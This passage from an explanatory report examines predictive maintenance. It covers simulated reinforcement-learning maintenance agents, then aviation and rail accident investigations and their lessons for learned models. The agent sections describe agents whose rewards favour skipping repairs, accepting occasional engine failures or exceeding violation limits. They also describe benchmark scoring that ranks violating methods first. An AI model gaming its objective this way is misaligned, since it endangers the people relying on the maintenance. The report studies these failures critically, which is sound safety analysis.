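| Single learning agent | 94.5% | 87.3% | 90.7% |
| Several coordinated agents | 96.2% | 92.1% | 93.5% |

Availability and mission success rose together, as the theory predicts when failures cause long outages. An engine repair in this simulation takes 120 hours, a sixth of the 720-hour run. But the repair agent's reward depends only on repair costs and time, so it would score best by repairing nothing. The incentive to maintain aircraft must come mainly from the agent that assigns them, whose reward includes availability.

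These figures provide little information about safety. The study doesn't count failures in flight separately, so readers can't distinguish an aborted sortie from a lost aircraft. The 30-day run is also too short to reveal much structural neglect, because structural parts average 500 flight hours between failures and few aircraft would fly that much in that time.

### An agent rewarded for inspecting less often

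Chen and Liu (2025), in *Sequential Multi-objective Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Approach for Predictive Maintenance*, came closest to the case of agents that stop maintaining. They trained two agents together on NASA's simulated turbofan engines. One decided at each inspection whether to replace the engine. The other decided how many flights to wait before the next inspection, up to 50, and received a larger reward for a longer wait as long as the engine was not too close to failure at that next inspection.

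Early in training, the inspection agent lengthened the gaps between inspections. This raised its reward but also the risk of failures, which reduced the replacement agent's reward. Because the agents were trained on the sum of the two rewards, the inspection agent later shortened the gaps slightly. In the final comparison, the pair averaged 32.5 flights between inspections, and none of the 130 test engines failed. Over ten repetitions, an average of 0.5 engines failed per run.

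The replacement agent's reward was about ten times as large as the inspection agent's, which limited the gaps between inspections. Giving more weight to inspection savings, or less to failures, would likely lead to longer gaps and more failures. The study did not vary the weights, so it doesn't show how much they would have to change for this to happen.

Chen and Liu also tested a simpler policy, which inspects after every flight and replaces an engine when its forecast remaining life falls below a fixed threshold. They set the cost at 20 for a failure, 10 for replacing an engine with more than 20 flights left, and 1 to 3 for replacements closer to failure. The last column below applies those costs to their counts.

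| Replacement threshold | Engines that failed, of 130 | Average life left at replacement | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 flights | 18 | 5.6 flights | 530 |
| 7 flights | 2 | 9.3 flights | 337 |
| 12 flights | 0 | 14.3 flights | 452 |
| 15 flights | 0 | 18.0 flights | 635 |

At these costs, the cheapest threshold, seven flights, lets two engines fail. The 12-flight threshold, which prevented every failure in the test, becomes cheaper only if a failure costs more than about 78, nearly four times the study's figure. Setting the cost of a jet engine failure equal to that of only two very early replacements is questionable. An agent trained to minimize this cost would have an incentive to accept occasional failures.

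### Keeping the limit separate from the reward

A common way to train an agent under a separate limit on violations is Lagrangian relaxation, which penalizes violations. The developer chooses the limit, and the algorithm sets the penalty by raising it for as long as the agent exceeds that limit. Andriotis and Papakonstantinou (2020), in *Deep reinforcement learning driven inspection and maintenance planning under incomplete information*, used this approach to plan inspections and repairs under limits on budget and lifetime risk, and their method outperformed established maintenance policies.

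But such methods don't always stay within their limits. In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) tested eight of them on a simulated plant that separates air into its gases. The agent runs three compressors for a month, decides when to maintain each one, and can buy gas from outside. Its reward counts only the costs of electricity and purchased gas. A separate score counts violations, including overdue maintenance, interrupted maintenance and unmet demand, and the agent should keep that score below 25.

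| Method | Operating cost | Violation score |
|---|---|---|
| TRPOLag | 1,273 | 19.9 |
| OnCRPO | 1,277 | 25.6 |
| CPO | 1,284 | 29.6 |
| FOCOPS | 1,143 | 616 |
| P3O | 1,188 | 752 |
| SACLag and SACPID | 274 | 11,461 |
| DDPGLag | 1,701 | 11,676 |

Only TRPOLag, which combines Lagrangian relaxation with small updates to the agent, stayed within the limit. SACLag and SACPID also increase the penalty for violations during training, but they exceeded the limit by a factor of more than 450. In a second version with random machine failures, TRPOLag and CPO both met the limit.

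The violation score doesn't measure how much maintenance the worst agents skipped. The simulator starts overdue maintenance itself, so no compressor can run indefinitely without it, and much of the score may come from unmet demand. An agent can keep its operating cost low by producing and buying too little gas.

The benchmark nevertheless ranks SACLag and SACPID as the best methods for this task. It scales costs and violations to a range from 0 to 1, then tries every weighting between the two. If the scaling covers all eight methods, SACLag and SACPID rank first for about 40% of the weightings and TRPOLag for about 36%. On this scale, the difference between 20 and 616 violations shrinks to 0.05. Ramanujam and colleagues warn that scaling can have this effect. An operator with a real limit on violations could avoid the problem by rejecting every method that exceeds it, then comparing the costs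 of the rest.

### From simulation to service

Researchers can use these simulations to study what an objective leads an agent to do, because they can let failures happen and repeat the experiment with one price changed. The simulations can't measure how often deployed systems behave this way. None of these studies put an agent in charge of real machines, where staff would notice a stopped bearing and could overrule the schedule.

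The agents also had information that operators lack. Those in the Hitachi study were given each bearing's true remaining life, or a health category based on it. Chen and Liu's inspection agent used forecasts, but its reward depended on the engine's true remaining life at the next inspection. An agent learning in service could not receive this feedback for engines replaced before they failed.

A simulator also contains only the failures its developers thought to include. Khorasgani and colleagues point out that real failures are often too rare and complex to simulate well, and they trained their agent on stored records instead. The records contained no repairs, so they added random ones. Si and colleagues say their system still needs more realistic physical models and trials with real aircraft data.

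An operator who tests an agent only on stored records that end before any engine fails could conclude that maintenance is a waste of money. Khorasgani and colleagues' two test sets illustrate this problem. In the first, ten engines ran until they failed. Never repairing them lost an average of 135.7 units per engine, while repairing each one ten cycles before failure earned 88.3. In the second, the records stopped before any engine failed, and never repairing earned an average of 96.

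## What aviation investigations show

The agents in the previous section neglected simulated machines. In the accidents below, people set the maintenance intervals and judged the warnings without a learned model. The investigations are still relevant to such models because they record what each inspection or sensor could detect, what people postponed or missed, and what evidence they had at the time.

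### Greasing a jackscrew less often

Alaska Airlines flight 261 crashed into the Pacific off California on January 31, 2000, killing all 88 people on board. The airplane, an MD-83, controlled its pitch partly by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing on top of its tail. A motor tilted the stabilizer by turning a steel jackscrew through a bronze nut. The nut is the part that wears, so mechanics have to grease the threads and measure the wear. According to the NTSB's *Anacapa Island, California* (2002), the nut's threads failed from excessive wear because the airline had not lubricated them enough. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, a review of lessons from the accident, estimates that about 90% of the thread thickness had worn away before the rest sheared off.

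In 1964, the designers of the original DC-9 specified greasing every 300 to 350 flight hours, and the manufacturer later recommended every 600 to 900 hours. The NTSB's full report lists the intervals Alaska Airlines used. A, B and C checks are packages of routine maintenance, with A checks the most frequent.

| From | Jackscrew greased every | What the airline changed |
|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | 700 hours | Greasing at every second B check |
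| March 1987 | 500 hours | B checks moved from 350 to 500 hours apart, with greasing at each one |
| July 1988 | 1,000 hours | B checks abolished, greasing moved to every eighth A check |
| February 1991 | 1,200 hours | A checks moved from 125 to 150 hours apart |
| December 1994 | 1,600 hours | A checks moved from 150 to 200 hours apart |
| July 1996 | 8 months, about 2,550 hours | Greasing put on its own schedule, with no limit in flight hours |
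| April 2000, after the crash | 650 hours | FAA order |

In 1991 and 1994, the interval between jackscrew greasings grew only because the airline scheduled its A checks further apart. The NTSB's chronology includes no separate justification for any increase before 1996. For the 1996 increase, the airline cited a new schedule for the MD-80 series that allowed an interval of 3,600 hours or 15 months.

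The FAA official who chaired the board responsible for that schedule testified that reliability data from the airlines and the manufacturer supported it. But the board had extended the whole C-check package without analyzing each task in it. Its members did not consider the earlier recommendation of 600 to 900 hours, and Boeing's design engineers did not know about the extension.

Alaska also lengthened the interval between wear measurements from about 5,000 flight hours to 30 months, or about 9,550 hours, according to BTW Media. Mechanics gauge wear by measuring end play, which is how far the screw can move within the nut. A new assembly has 0.003 to 0.010 inches of end play, the limit is 0.040 inches, and the manufacturer expected wear of about 0.001 inches per 1,000 hours.

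The World Socialist Web Site (2000) reported that at the accident airplane's last end-play check, in 1997, mechanics measured 0.040 inches and recommended replacing the part, but a re-check gave 0.033. That difference represents up to 7,000 hours of expected wear. The NTSB later concluded that the airplane's end-play checks had very low reliability.

The nut wore about ten times as fast as expected. Even at the expected rate, and assuming the 0.033 measurement was correct, it would have passed the limit after 7,000 hours, well before the next check. The airplane crashed about two months before that check was due. Under the old 5,000-hour interval, mechanics would have measured the nut again about a year before the crash.

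In 1967, the manufacturer already knew of six jackscrews on the related DC-9 that were wearing 5.6 to 7.3 times as fast as expected. It changed the materials, but in 1990 an airline reported a DC-9 nut wearing 5.7 times as fast as expected. The manufacturer then surveyed operators and found a reassuring average wear rate of 0.0013 inches per 1,000 hours for the MD-80 series, but the results did not show how much individual jackscrews varied.

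The longer greasing interval did not wear out jackscrews by itself. In inspections after the crash, six of Alaska's 34 MD-80s had reportable problems. US Airways, which also greased every 2,500 hours, had none among 62, according to The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000). This is consistent with the NTSB's finding that extending the interval made a missed or inadequate lubrication more likely to lead to excessive wear.

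If mechanics miss one greasing, the threads go 1,400 hours without fresh grease on a 700-hour schedule and 5,100 hours on a 2,550-hour schedule. The mechanic who last greased the accident airplane said the job took about an hour, while Boeing estimated 4.5 person-hours. The passage that carries grease to the threads was also plugged with dry residue.

Of the three causes distinguished in the first section, the objective was probably the main one here. The FAA describes adjusting intervals to fit an airline's operational needs as normal industry practice, and at several steps the jackscrew's maintenance intervals simply followed the schedule of checks. The 1997 re-check could also count as an overridden warning, although the airline had a measurement to justify its decision.

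After the accident, the NTSB recommended that any interval for a critical part include a margin for missed or badly done work. For the jackscrew, it wanted at least two chances to detect excessive wear before it became dangerous. At the fastest rate reported in 1967, a new nut would reach the 0.040-inch limit in about 4,500 hours. Fitting two checks into that time would require one about every 2,250 hours, less than a quarter of Alaska's interval.

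### An inspection that was not yet due

On November 4, 2025, UPS flight 2976, an MD-11 freighter, lost its left engine as it took off from Louisville, Kentucky. The accident killed three crew members and 12 people on the ground (Homendy, 2026, *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976*). Each wing engine hangs from a pylon. Two metal loops called lugs, which hold a steel bearing, attach the rear of the pylon to the wing.

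The bearing's outer ring, or race, had broken in two. Fatigue cracks covered about 75% of the fracture surface, according to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*, and both lugs also had fatigue cracks. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* states that the airplane had completed 21,043 cycles, each a takeoff and landing. A special inspection of the lugs was not due until 29,200 cycles.

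Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) reports that in 2014 Boeing, which had taken over the MD-11's original manufacturer, asked the FAA to postpone this inspection from 19,900 cycles to 29,260. Boeing based the request on a fatigue calculation from the airplane's certification, and the FAA approved it. Under the original threshold, the inspection would have come due 1,143 cycles before the crash. Whether it would have prevented the crash depends on when the cracks in the lugs became large enough to detect.

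The bearings had a record of early failure before the application. AVweb's *Guest Post*, by a former Boeing safety engineer, lists five failures between 2002 and 2009, at 6,058 to 13,650 cycles. All five occurred before the original threshold and at less than half the new one.

Boeing's engineers had calculated that if one lug broke, the other would hold the engine, so they did not treat these failures as dangerous. After a mechanic found a broken race and a cracked lug in 2007, Boeing's internal safety board decided the problem was not a safety issue. In 2008 and 2011, Boeing sent operators service letters, which are typically used for routine information. Boeing used them to recommend a redesigned bearing but did not mention damage to the lugs. UPS reviewed both letters and decided it did not need to act.

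The original manufacturer may have understood the risk better. Former crash investigator Jeff Guzzetti told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that in 1980 the manufacturer had described failures of this kind of race as a safety-of-flight condition.

Boeing also relied on visual inspections of the mount, which it assumed would happen every 30 months because two kinds of inspection alternated on 60-month schedules. UPS had a 72-month interval for both and had last done them on the same day in October 2021, four years before the crash. Mechanics had greased the bearing 17 days before the crash, but that task was not one of the two inspections.

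The visual check would also have missed a race that had cracked through most of its thickness. Boeing told mechanics to look for a race sticking out beyond the lugs, which happens only after the race has broken in two.

The NTSB found ten earlier failures of these bearings. Operators had reported seven to Boeing and four to the FAA, but only two to both, and one to neither. An FAA adviser testified that information about the cracked lug in the 2007 case never reached the safety review process, and that this information might have changed the decision.

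UPS never required the detailed inspections that could have revealed the problem. The airline's explanation is that Boeing had wrongly said a bearing failure would not endanger the flight (Funk, 2026, *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed*). When UPS inspected its 26 MD-11s after the crash, it found broken bearing races on three.

These facts are more consistent with a bad prediction than with a good one that was ignored. Boeing's engineers predicted that the second lug would hold, and later failures did not lead them to revise it. The NTSB has not established a probable cause, but in May 2026 it said it hoped to have answers within a year (NTSB, 2026).

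MD-11s may now fly again if their operators inspect them more often and replace the bearings every 4,000 cycles, according to NTD's *NTSB Hearing on UPS Cargo Crash Reveals Systemic Gaps*. That limit is about a third below the earliest failure on AVweb's list, and it doesn't depend on anyone spotting a crack.

### Cracks that inspectors explained away

On February 20, 2021, a fan blade broke off in the right engine of United Airlines flight 328, a Boeing 777, about five minutes after it left Denver. Parts of the engine's casing fell onto the suburb of Broomfield. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* lists 239 people on board, none of them hurt.

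The engine's manufacturer, Pratt & Whitney, inspected its hollow titanium blades with thermal acoustic imaging. This method shakes a blade with sound, which makes the faces of a crack rub together, and an infrared camera detects the resulting heat. Denver7 reported that an inspection in 2016 had found several faint signals in this blade, two of them where the fatigue crack started. Inspectors attributed the signals to something other than a crack, and the blade stayed in service.

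The flight 328 blade also passed a second review. After another United 777, flight 1175, lost a fan blade of the same type in February 2018, Pratt & Whitney reviewed its old inspection data for all 9,600 overhauled blades. According to Aviation Week's *Fan Blade Fatigue Evidence In United 777 Engine Failure*, that included the 2016 images of the flight 328 blade. About 300 blades were removed from service, but the flight 328 blade stayed in service and broke 2,979 cycles after its last inspection.

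On flight 1175, warning signs appeared even longer before the engine failure. The NTSB (2021) found that images from March 2010 and July 2015 both showed a signal where the blade later cracked. In 2015, an inspector marked it "paint". According to BloombergQuint's *Pratt & Whitney Training Cited in 2018 United Jet Engine Failure*, Pratt & Whitney classed the inspection method as a new and emerging technology and never created specific training for it.

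The two inspections of this blade were not independent, because the images showed a similar signal in the same place and inspectors could misread it the same way both times. Inspecting the blade more often might only have produced more images in which inspectors mistook the signal for paint.

In both failures, the equipment had picked up a signal, but the warning was overridden. For flight 328, the NTSB also found that Pratt & Whitney had not called for inspections often enough, which gave small cracks time to grow undetected, according to The Colorado Sun.

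### Gears that cracked almost without warning

For decades, offshore helicopters have carried equipment that monitors their gearboxes. A health and usage monitoring system (HUMS) records vibration and raises an alert when a measurement passes a threshold. Magnetic chip detectors in the gearbox catch steel particles that break off worn gears and bearings. A large enough particle, or a cluster of small ones, closes an electrical circuit and triggers a warning.

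On April 1, 2009, a Super Puma helicopter registered G-REDL lost its main rotor over the North Sea, killing all 16 people on board. One of the small planet gears in its main gearbox had broken from fatigue. On March 25, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, maintenance staff had responded to a HUMS alert and found a particle on the chip detector. The helicopter flew another 36 hours before the accident.

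The particle came from the failing gear, but no one recognized this at the time. IMechE reported that the operator had begun planning to replace the gearbox with one from another helicopter. *Aircraft Accident Report 2/2011* (2011), from the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), lists how staff handled the particle as a contributory factor. It also finds that existing detection methods gave no further sign of the damage after March 25.

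The gearbox contained a ring of magnets that reduced the chance of debris from the planet gears reaching a detector. A particle can also stick to a detector without closing the circuit, according to AIN (2012), so debris may be present even when the HUMS gives no alert. The flight recorder logged chips three minutes before the gear failed, FlightGlobal reported, but the crew's first sign of trouble was a drop in oil pressure 20 seconds before the rotor came off.

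Chip detectors work best for spalling, the gradual flaking seen in the freight bearing. The AAIB found too little surface damage on the recovered parts of the gear to match the usual pattern. A crack that grows inward sheds little metal, so it can break a gear before the detectors catch much debris.

The AAIB recommended that the manufacturer find additional ways to detect gearbox damage, such as analyzing debris in the oil, for this model and its successor, the EC225. On April 29, 2016, an EC225 registered as LN-OJF lost its main rotor near Turøy, Norway, and all 13 people on board died. A planet gear at the same stage of the gearbox had again broken from fatigue, this time without any warning from the chip detectors.

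European regulators later allowed the type to fly again with a less heavily stressed gear design, a shorter life limit for the gears and closer monitoring of debris. The new design and shorter life limit reduce the risk even when the monitors detect nothing.

In the G-REDL accident, a warning went unrecognized, and the monitoring system then gave no further warnings. LN-OJF is the clearest case of a system that could not detect the failure in advance. Its operator had no warning to override, and no alarm threshold would have helped if the sensors received no signal.

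### What accident reports leave out

These accidents can't show how often health monitoring works. Suppose ten gearboxes develop a dangerous fault and monitoring catches nine. Workshops replace those nine and only the tenth leads to an accident report, so someone reading only accident reports would see monitoring fail every time.

Counting the successes is also difficult, because no one can know whether a gearbox removed after an alert would have failed. A useful estimate of the benefit would need the number of alerts, the workshop findings after each one, and the number of faults that appeared without an alert.

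The cases do provide some evidence for monitoring. The chip detector on G-REDL detected a particle early enough for the operator to ground the helicopter. That is one usable warning across the two Super Puma failures, and two failures are far too few to estimate a detection rate.

The evidence is stronger for inspections that target a known fault. After flight 328, inspections across the fleet revealed nine more cracked fan blades, according to FlightGlobal. After flight 261, inspectors found severely worn jackscrew nuts on two more Alaska airplanes, Aviation Maintenance Magazine reported. These finds and the three broken bearings at UPS probably prevented further failures, but in each case inspectors knew where to look because of an earlier accident.

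### What would carry over to a learned model

Airlines and manufacturers took years without an accident as evidence that their maintenance intervals were safe, and a model trained on the same records could easily lead to the same conclusion. These records are much weaker evidence than they seem. If a fleet flies n hours without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n per hour. US guidance now calls for catastrophic failures to occur less than about once per billion flight hours, and showing this from experience alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. Alaska's 34 MD-80s, which together flew about 130,000 hours a year, would have needed about 23,000 years.

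Missing and incorrect records would affect a model as well. Before July 2000, airlines did not have to record end-play measurements that were within the limits, so a model's training data might have included no history of gradual wear. A model trained on the FAA's reports of MD-11 bearing failures would have had data on four of the ten failures. A model trained on fan-blade images, with the inspectors' notes as labels, would have learned to attribute some heat signals from cracks to paint.

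Because hazards are rare, a model can also look accurate while dismissing every report. Aviation Week reports that Boeing sends the FAA about 4,000 safety reports a year, of which 50 to 100 lead to mandatory action. A model that dismissed them all would be right at least 97.5% of the time. Weighting missed dangers more heavily than false alarms, as described earlier, would discourage this, but only if the people who set the weights knew which failures were dangerous. Boeing's engineers had misjudged this, and a model that used their classification as an input would have repeated the mistake.

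A model would make some of the human problems less likely. It could reassess each maintenance task separately instead of extending a whole package, and could compare all images of a blade in the same way. With access to pooled reports, it could also have linked the bearing failures recorded in several companies' files. At the NTSB hearing, a Boeing manager could not explain why the company had reported only some of these failures to the FAA, because it no longer had the records. A well-designed system would keep a log of its inputs and decisions.

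A model could also make deferral faster. Alaska's greasing interval grew from 500 to 2,550 hours over more than nine years, and the airline and the FAA could have objected at each step. A program that recalculated the schedule every night could make the same change at once across the whole fleet, unless someone had limited how far it could move an interval without approval.

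## What rail investigations show

A railroad can check a part every time a train passes a sensor, while mechanics inspected most of the aircraft parts in the previous section only every few months or years. In the three cases below, sensors recorded signs of the failure between 41 minutes and 22 hours before the accident, but trains kept running. None involved a learned prediction model. People set the maintenance intervals, and the alarms used fixed rules.

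### An overdue overhaul in Singapore

On September 25, 2024, a train on Singapore's East-West Line lost an axle box, the housing that holds the bearings at one end of an axle. Four wheels came off the rails, and the train damaged about 2,550 meters of track and trackside equipment. Passengers had already got off, and no one was hurt. Repairs closed part of the line for six days. The Land Transport Authority (LTA), which regulates the railway and owns its trains, later fined the operator, SMRT, S$2.4 million.

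SMRT scheduled overhauls of its trains' axle boxes every 500,000 km, or about every 3.3 years at its usual mileage. In an overhaul, workshop staff take each box apart, clean and inspect the bearings, and pack them with fresh grease. The manufacturer recommended doing this every two years, according to the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *East-West Line Faulty Train Incident* (2025). SMRT had used its own interval since 1987 and reported no trouble with the axle boxes, but it had no records explaining why it chose that interval.

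According to LTA's *Findings of Investigation into the Train Derailment Incident on the East-West Line*, SMRT last overhauled this train in July 2018, then extended the overhaul interval to 575,000 km in August 2022 and to 750,000 km in August 2024. The axle box failed at 690,000 km.

SMRT's internal rules allowed a 10% extension without a technical assessment. Senior managers had to approve extensions of up to 15%, up to 25%, and beyond 25%. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau found records of approval for the extensions up to 15% and beyond 25%, but none for the extension up to 25%.

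At 110,000 to 150,000 km a year, the train probably passed its approved limit of 575,000 km between nine months and a year before the accident. By August 2024, it had probably covered more than half of the extra distance that managers were then approving.

The pandemic had delayed the first of SMRT's new trains by a year and a half, and SMRT was retiring the old fleet as replacements arrived. Overhauling a train that will soon be scrapped can look wasteful, and it takes the train out of service when spare trains are scarce. In December 2023, SMRT did begin overhauling the 38 old trains that needed it. The train in the accident was not among the 18 it had finished by that day.

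### What the fleet's reliability could not reveal

SMRT based the extensions on the performance of the whole fleet. LTA found that because axle boxes rarely fail, the company did no detailed engineering and risk assessment of running them for longer.

A fleet's fault total is a poor guide to how often a rare failure occurs. Suppose a fleet has 100 faults a year, mostly in doors, brakes and electronics, and one axle box failure every 50 years. If longer maintenance intervals made axle box failures ten times as frequent, the expected total would rise from 100.02 to 100.2 faults a year. Chance alone typically moves such a total by about ten. The total could even fall if the operator repaired some troublesome doors in the same year.

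Most of SMRT's record also came from axle boxes that it had overhauled on time. Trains of this model had gone through eight to ten overhauls since 1987, at intervals of 500,000 km. Their good record supported keeping that interval but gave little evidence about a longer one, as with the fleet without failures described in the section on recorded data.

Some trains had run past the limit, but even if none of their axle boxes had failed, that would have been weak evidence of safety. The 20 trains still waiting for an overhaul had 960 axle boxes. If every box had run 100,000 km beyond the limit without failing, the 95% upper confidence bound would still allow three failures among them over the next 100,000 km. That calculation assumes that the risk does not grow with distance, and SMRT needed to find out whether it did.

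The workshop could have supplied better evidence from the 864 axle boxes on the 18 trains it overhauled. Comparing the condition of the grease in each box with its mileage would have given some idea of how long grease lasts. After the accident, investigators found degraded grease in other axle boxes on the same train.

The evidence does not establish that the deferral caused the failure. LTA's advisers considered degraded grease a likely cause, but the grease in the failed box had burnt away. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau could not determine whether the bearings or the rubber-and-metal springs connecting the box to the train's frame failed first. The missed overhaul would have covered both. The Bureau concluded that the quality of these parts was no longer assured beyond 500,000 km. Nobody could therefore have known whether the risk had increased, which meets one of the first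 section's conditions for a lost safety margin.

The six-day closure also reduced uptime, so even an operator that ignored safety had a reason to overhaul the train. But SMRT's records contained no such event to include in its calculations.

### A correct warning without a train number

SMRT monitored its axle boxes more closely than the rules required. It had fitted them with stickers that blacken permanently at 82°C and 93°C, and in 2014 it voluntarily installed an infrared detector beside the track. A visual check 15 days before the accident found nothing wrong. In the days after the check, the box that later failed ran slightly hotter than the others on the train, but never above 65°C, the top of the normal range.

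At 7:23 a.m. on the day of the accident, the detector measured 118°C. Any reading above 90°C triggers a warning, and SMRT's procedure was to withdraw the train immediately. But a separate radio sensor had failed to read the train's number, so the screen showed a "Null ID". The controller thought the warning was false and did nothing. The train carried passengers for another 90 minutes, until staff reported a burning smell and SMRT took it out of service.

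The two readings came from different sensors, so the missing number was not evidence that the temperature was wrong. If the radio sensor fails as often for cool trains as for hot ones, a warning without a number is as likely to be real as any other. The controller could probably have identified the train by other means, since about an hour later staff used camera footage to identify the train producing the smell.

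Staff had reported earlier Null IDs to supervisors, but the fault remained, and controllers' training did not cover it. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau suggests that repeated exposure to apparent false alarms may have desensitized the controllers. Their belief that the warnings were false would also have been hard to correct, because if nobody follows up a Null ID warning, nobody learns that it was real unless the part fails in service.

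SMRT has since corrected the identification fault. Staff must now also send serious warnings to the operations control center, in case the first controller misses one. This protects against a moment's inattention, but it would add little if both teams believed that a certain type of warning was always false. SMRT now uses data analysis to look for abnormal temperatures before they reach the alarm level. LTA requires operators to report overhaul extensions, a rule discussed in the section on regulated trials.

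### A low-priority alert in Ohio

The freight train that derailed at East Palestine on February 3, 2023, passed 11 hot-box detectors in its last 120 miles or so. The Federal Railroad Administration reconstructed how one of its bearings failed.

| Time | Place | Temperature above surrounding air | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:45–7:13 p.m. | Eight detectors | 21–44°F | No alert |
| 7:47 p.m. | Sebring | 38°F | No alert |
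| 8:13 p.m. | Salem | 103°F | Low-priority alert to the monitoring desk |
| 8:46 p.m. | New Waterford | No detector | A security camera films the bearing glowing |
| 8:52 p.m. | East Palestine | 253°F | Alarm by radio to the crew at 8:53 |
| 8:54 p.m. | East Palestine | – | Train derails |

The railroad, Norfolk Southern, had set its system to radio a crew only if a bearing was more than 200°F hotter than the surrounding air. Only the monitoring desk received alerts for bearings 170°F to 200°F hotter than the air, bearings 115°F hotter than the one at the other end of the axle, and readings that rose steadily or jumped. The Salem reading was far below the fixed limits but triggered the alert for a jump.

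One analyst, working from home on a 12-hour shift, monitored the alerts for Norfolk Southern's entire network. When this alert came in at 8:13 p.m., the analyst was dealing with three top-priority alerts on other trains and did not notice it. Even if the analyst had noticed it, the procedures did not require stopping the train. They required the analyst to monitor the bearing, talk to the crew and email the operations center, with no deadline. An inspection was mandatory only after a different alert, based on a rising trend across several detectors.

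The jump was more informative than its low priority suggested. The bearing's first nine readings had varied by only 23°F over five hours, but between Sebring and Salem it heated by 65°F in about 11 miles.

The Salem reading also understated the danger. As the detector measured 103°F, a nearby security camera filmed flames and sparks coming from the bearing. Investigators tested the detectors at Sebring, Salem and East Palestine and found that they worked as intended. Recalibrating them would probably not have prevented the low reading, because an infrared detector can measure only the outside of a bearing.

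Thirty-eight cars derailed. Three tank cars broke open, and their contents fed a fire that damaged 12 more cars. About 2,100 residents had to leave their homes for five days. The derailment caused no reported deaths, but Norfolk Southern reported 24 minor injuries from inhaling fumes during the fire and cleanup.

Norfolk Southern's limits were higher than the typical ones given in the first section, but the Salem reading would probably not have triggered the typical limits either. A healthy bearing runs 20°F to 25°F above air temperature, so if the other bearing on the axle was sound, the two differed by about 80°F, which is below the typical limit of 95°F.

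An extra detector halfway between Salem and East Palestine might have helped more. If the bearing heated at a steady rate after Salem, that detector would have measured about 178°F some 20 minutes before the derailment. Under the 2023 settings, that reading would only have triggered a second alert to the same busy analyst. If the crew had received an alarm at 170°F, they might have had time to stop. The actual reading could have been lower, because bearings tend to heat faster as they near failure.

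Railroads still had considerable freedom over these settings in July 2024, when the Federal Railroad Administration noted that it did not regulate trackside detectors. NTSB's *Recommendation Report* (2025) lists the failure of trackside monitoring to diagnose the hot bearing in time among the accident's safety issues. Some US sites have acoustic detectors, which can detect a damaged bearing by its noise before it heats up.

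### A voltage drop before the Adamuz collision

On January 18, 2026, a high-speed train run by the private company Iryo derailed near Adamuz in southern Spain and crossed into the path of a train run by the state company Renfe. The collision killed 46 people and injured 150, as Blasco and Blackburn reported in *Railway track broke day before train accident that killed 46* (2026).

The signaling system on this line uses track circuits, which pass a small current through each section of rail. When a train enters a section, its wheels connect the two rails, the measured voltage falls, and the system treats the section as occupied. A broken rail can also lower the voltage, but the drop may be small if current can still pass.

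*Adamuz accident investigators warn of risk of another tragedy* (Sáiz-Pardo, 2026) reports that AITAT, Spain's transport accident investigator, found a voltage drop at Adamuz from 2.182 to 1.540 volts at 9:47 p.m. on January 17, after a Renfe train passed. The voltage stayed there until the accident. The neighboring track showed no similar change, which makes weather or another shared cause unlikely. AITAT considers the evidence consistent with a rail that was broken for about 22 hours while 47 trains ran over it. The rail's fastenings can hold the broken ends in place at first, but each passing train may loosen them.

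Wheel marks support this account. Within days of the accident, AITAT's predecessor, CIAF (2026), found notches on the wheels of three earlier trains that matched those on the derailed train.

The Civil Guard, the police force investigating for the court, reported the same voltage drop in April. The signaling system gives a warning only when the voltage falls to 0.78 volts, according to Ara's *The Adamuz track broke 22 hours before the accident*. A separate maintenance system recorded the drop to about 1.5 volts but was not set up to raise an automatic alert, "due to lack of reliability", according to the Civil Guard. The police also found that Adif, the state company that manages the track, normally requires such systems to be designed to detect broken rails, but had not done so at Adamuz.

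### Adif's reply

Adif disputes this interpretation. Company sources told Ara that a drop of 0.7 volts can have causes other than a broken rail. They said the threshold for treating a section as occupied is 1 volt, which the reading never reached. In their view, the system exists only to locate trains.

Adif's president, Pedro Marco, said that no system can yet detect a broken rail in real time and that the railway industry has not settled how to build one. He argued that the Civil Guard had misread highly technical data (Ara's *The president of Adif casts doubt on the Civil Guard's report* (2026)). Adif also says that its maintenance followed the rules and that the known defects in the track's level were within limits and did not require immediate action (El Español's *Adif defiende que cumplió la normativa* (2026)).

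Later evidence supports part of this defense. *Investigadores del accidente de Adamuz concluyen que no hay un sistema* (Alba, 2026) reports that Adif has acknowledged 44 complete rail breaks on the high-speed network since 2017. Track circuits detected 18 of them, infrastructure workers found 17, and train drivers found nine. Because track circuits missed 59% of the breaks, they can't be relied on to find the next one, and AITAT agrees that no existing system guarantees detection before another train arrives. The 17 breaks that workers found are also a reason for caution about replacing people with sensors, an issue in the US track-inspection waiver discussed in a later section.

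Track circuits found more breaks than either workers or drivers did, so their readings seem to contain useful information about broken rails. But according to Diario de Navarra's *Adif sabía que había riesgo "catastrófico"* (2026), Adif received a written warning in 2024 that the system might fail to detect a broken rail, with potentially catastrophic results. AITAT criticizes the failure to fix this known weakness and believes that detecting the break would "in all probability" have prevented the derailment.

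Without waiting for its final report, AITAT recommended better detection of rail breaks that occur between trains, according to El Español's *La AITAT cree que el choque de Adamuz fue por una rotura* (2026). The court's experts think the rail most likely broke because of a combination of a badly made weld, settled ground, and the forces from moving trains (RTVE, *Los peritos apuntan a la rotura de la soldadura como principal causa*, 2026).

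In April, the Civil Guard found nothing irregular in how the rail was welded. But in its November report, it concluded that the key weld broke the rules and the track had an abnormal number of defects. It also indicated that Adif had received warnings, according to RTVE's *La Guardia Civil señala fallos en la seguridad de la vía* (2026). Europa Press' *Víctimas de Adamuz piden judicialmente la paralización del tráfico ferroviario* (2026) reported on December 3 that a victims' association had asked a court to halt rail traffic until it was proven safe.

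### What an alert at Adamuz would have cost

Whether Adif should have switched on an alert depends partly on what staff would do in response. Suppose a voltage drop of this size has a harmless cause 199 times out of 200. Closing the line each time would be very disruptive, but staff could instead send the next train through slowly and have the driver look for damage. By the threshold formula in the section on training, this is worthwhile if missing a broken rail is more than 199 times as bad as slowing one train, which it clearly is, since a miss can kill dozens of people.

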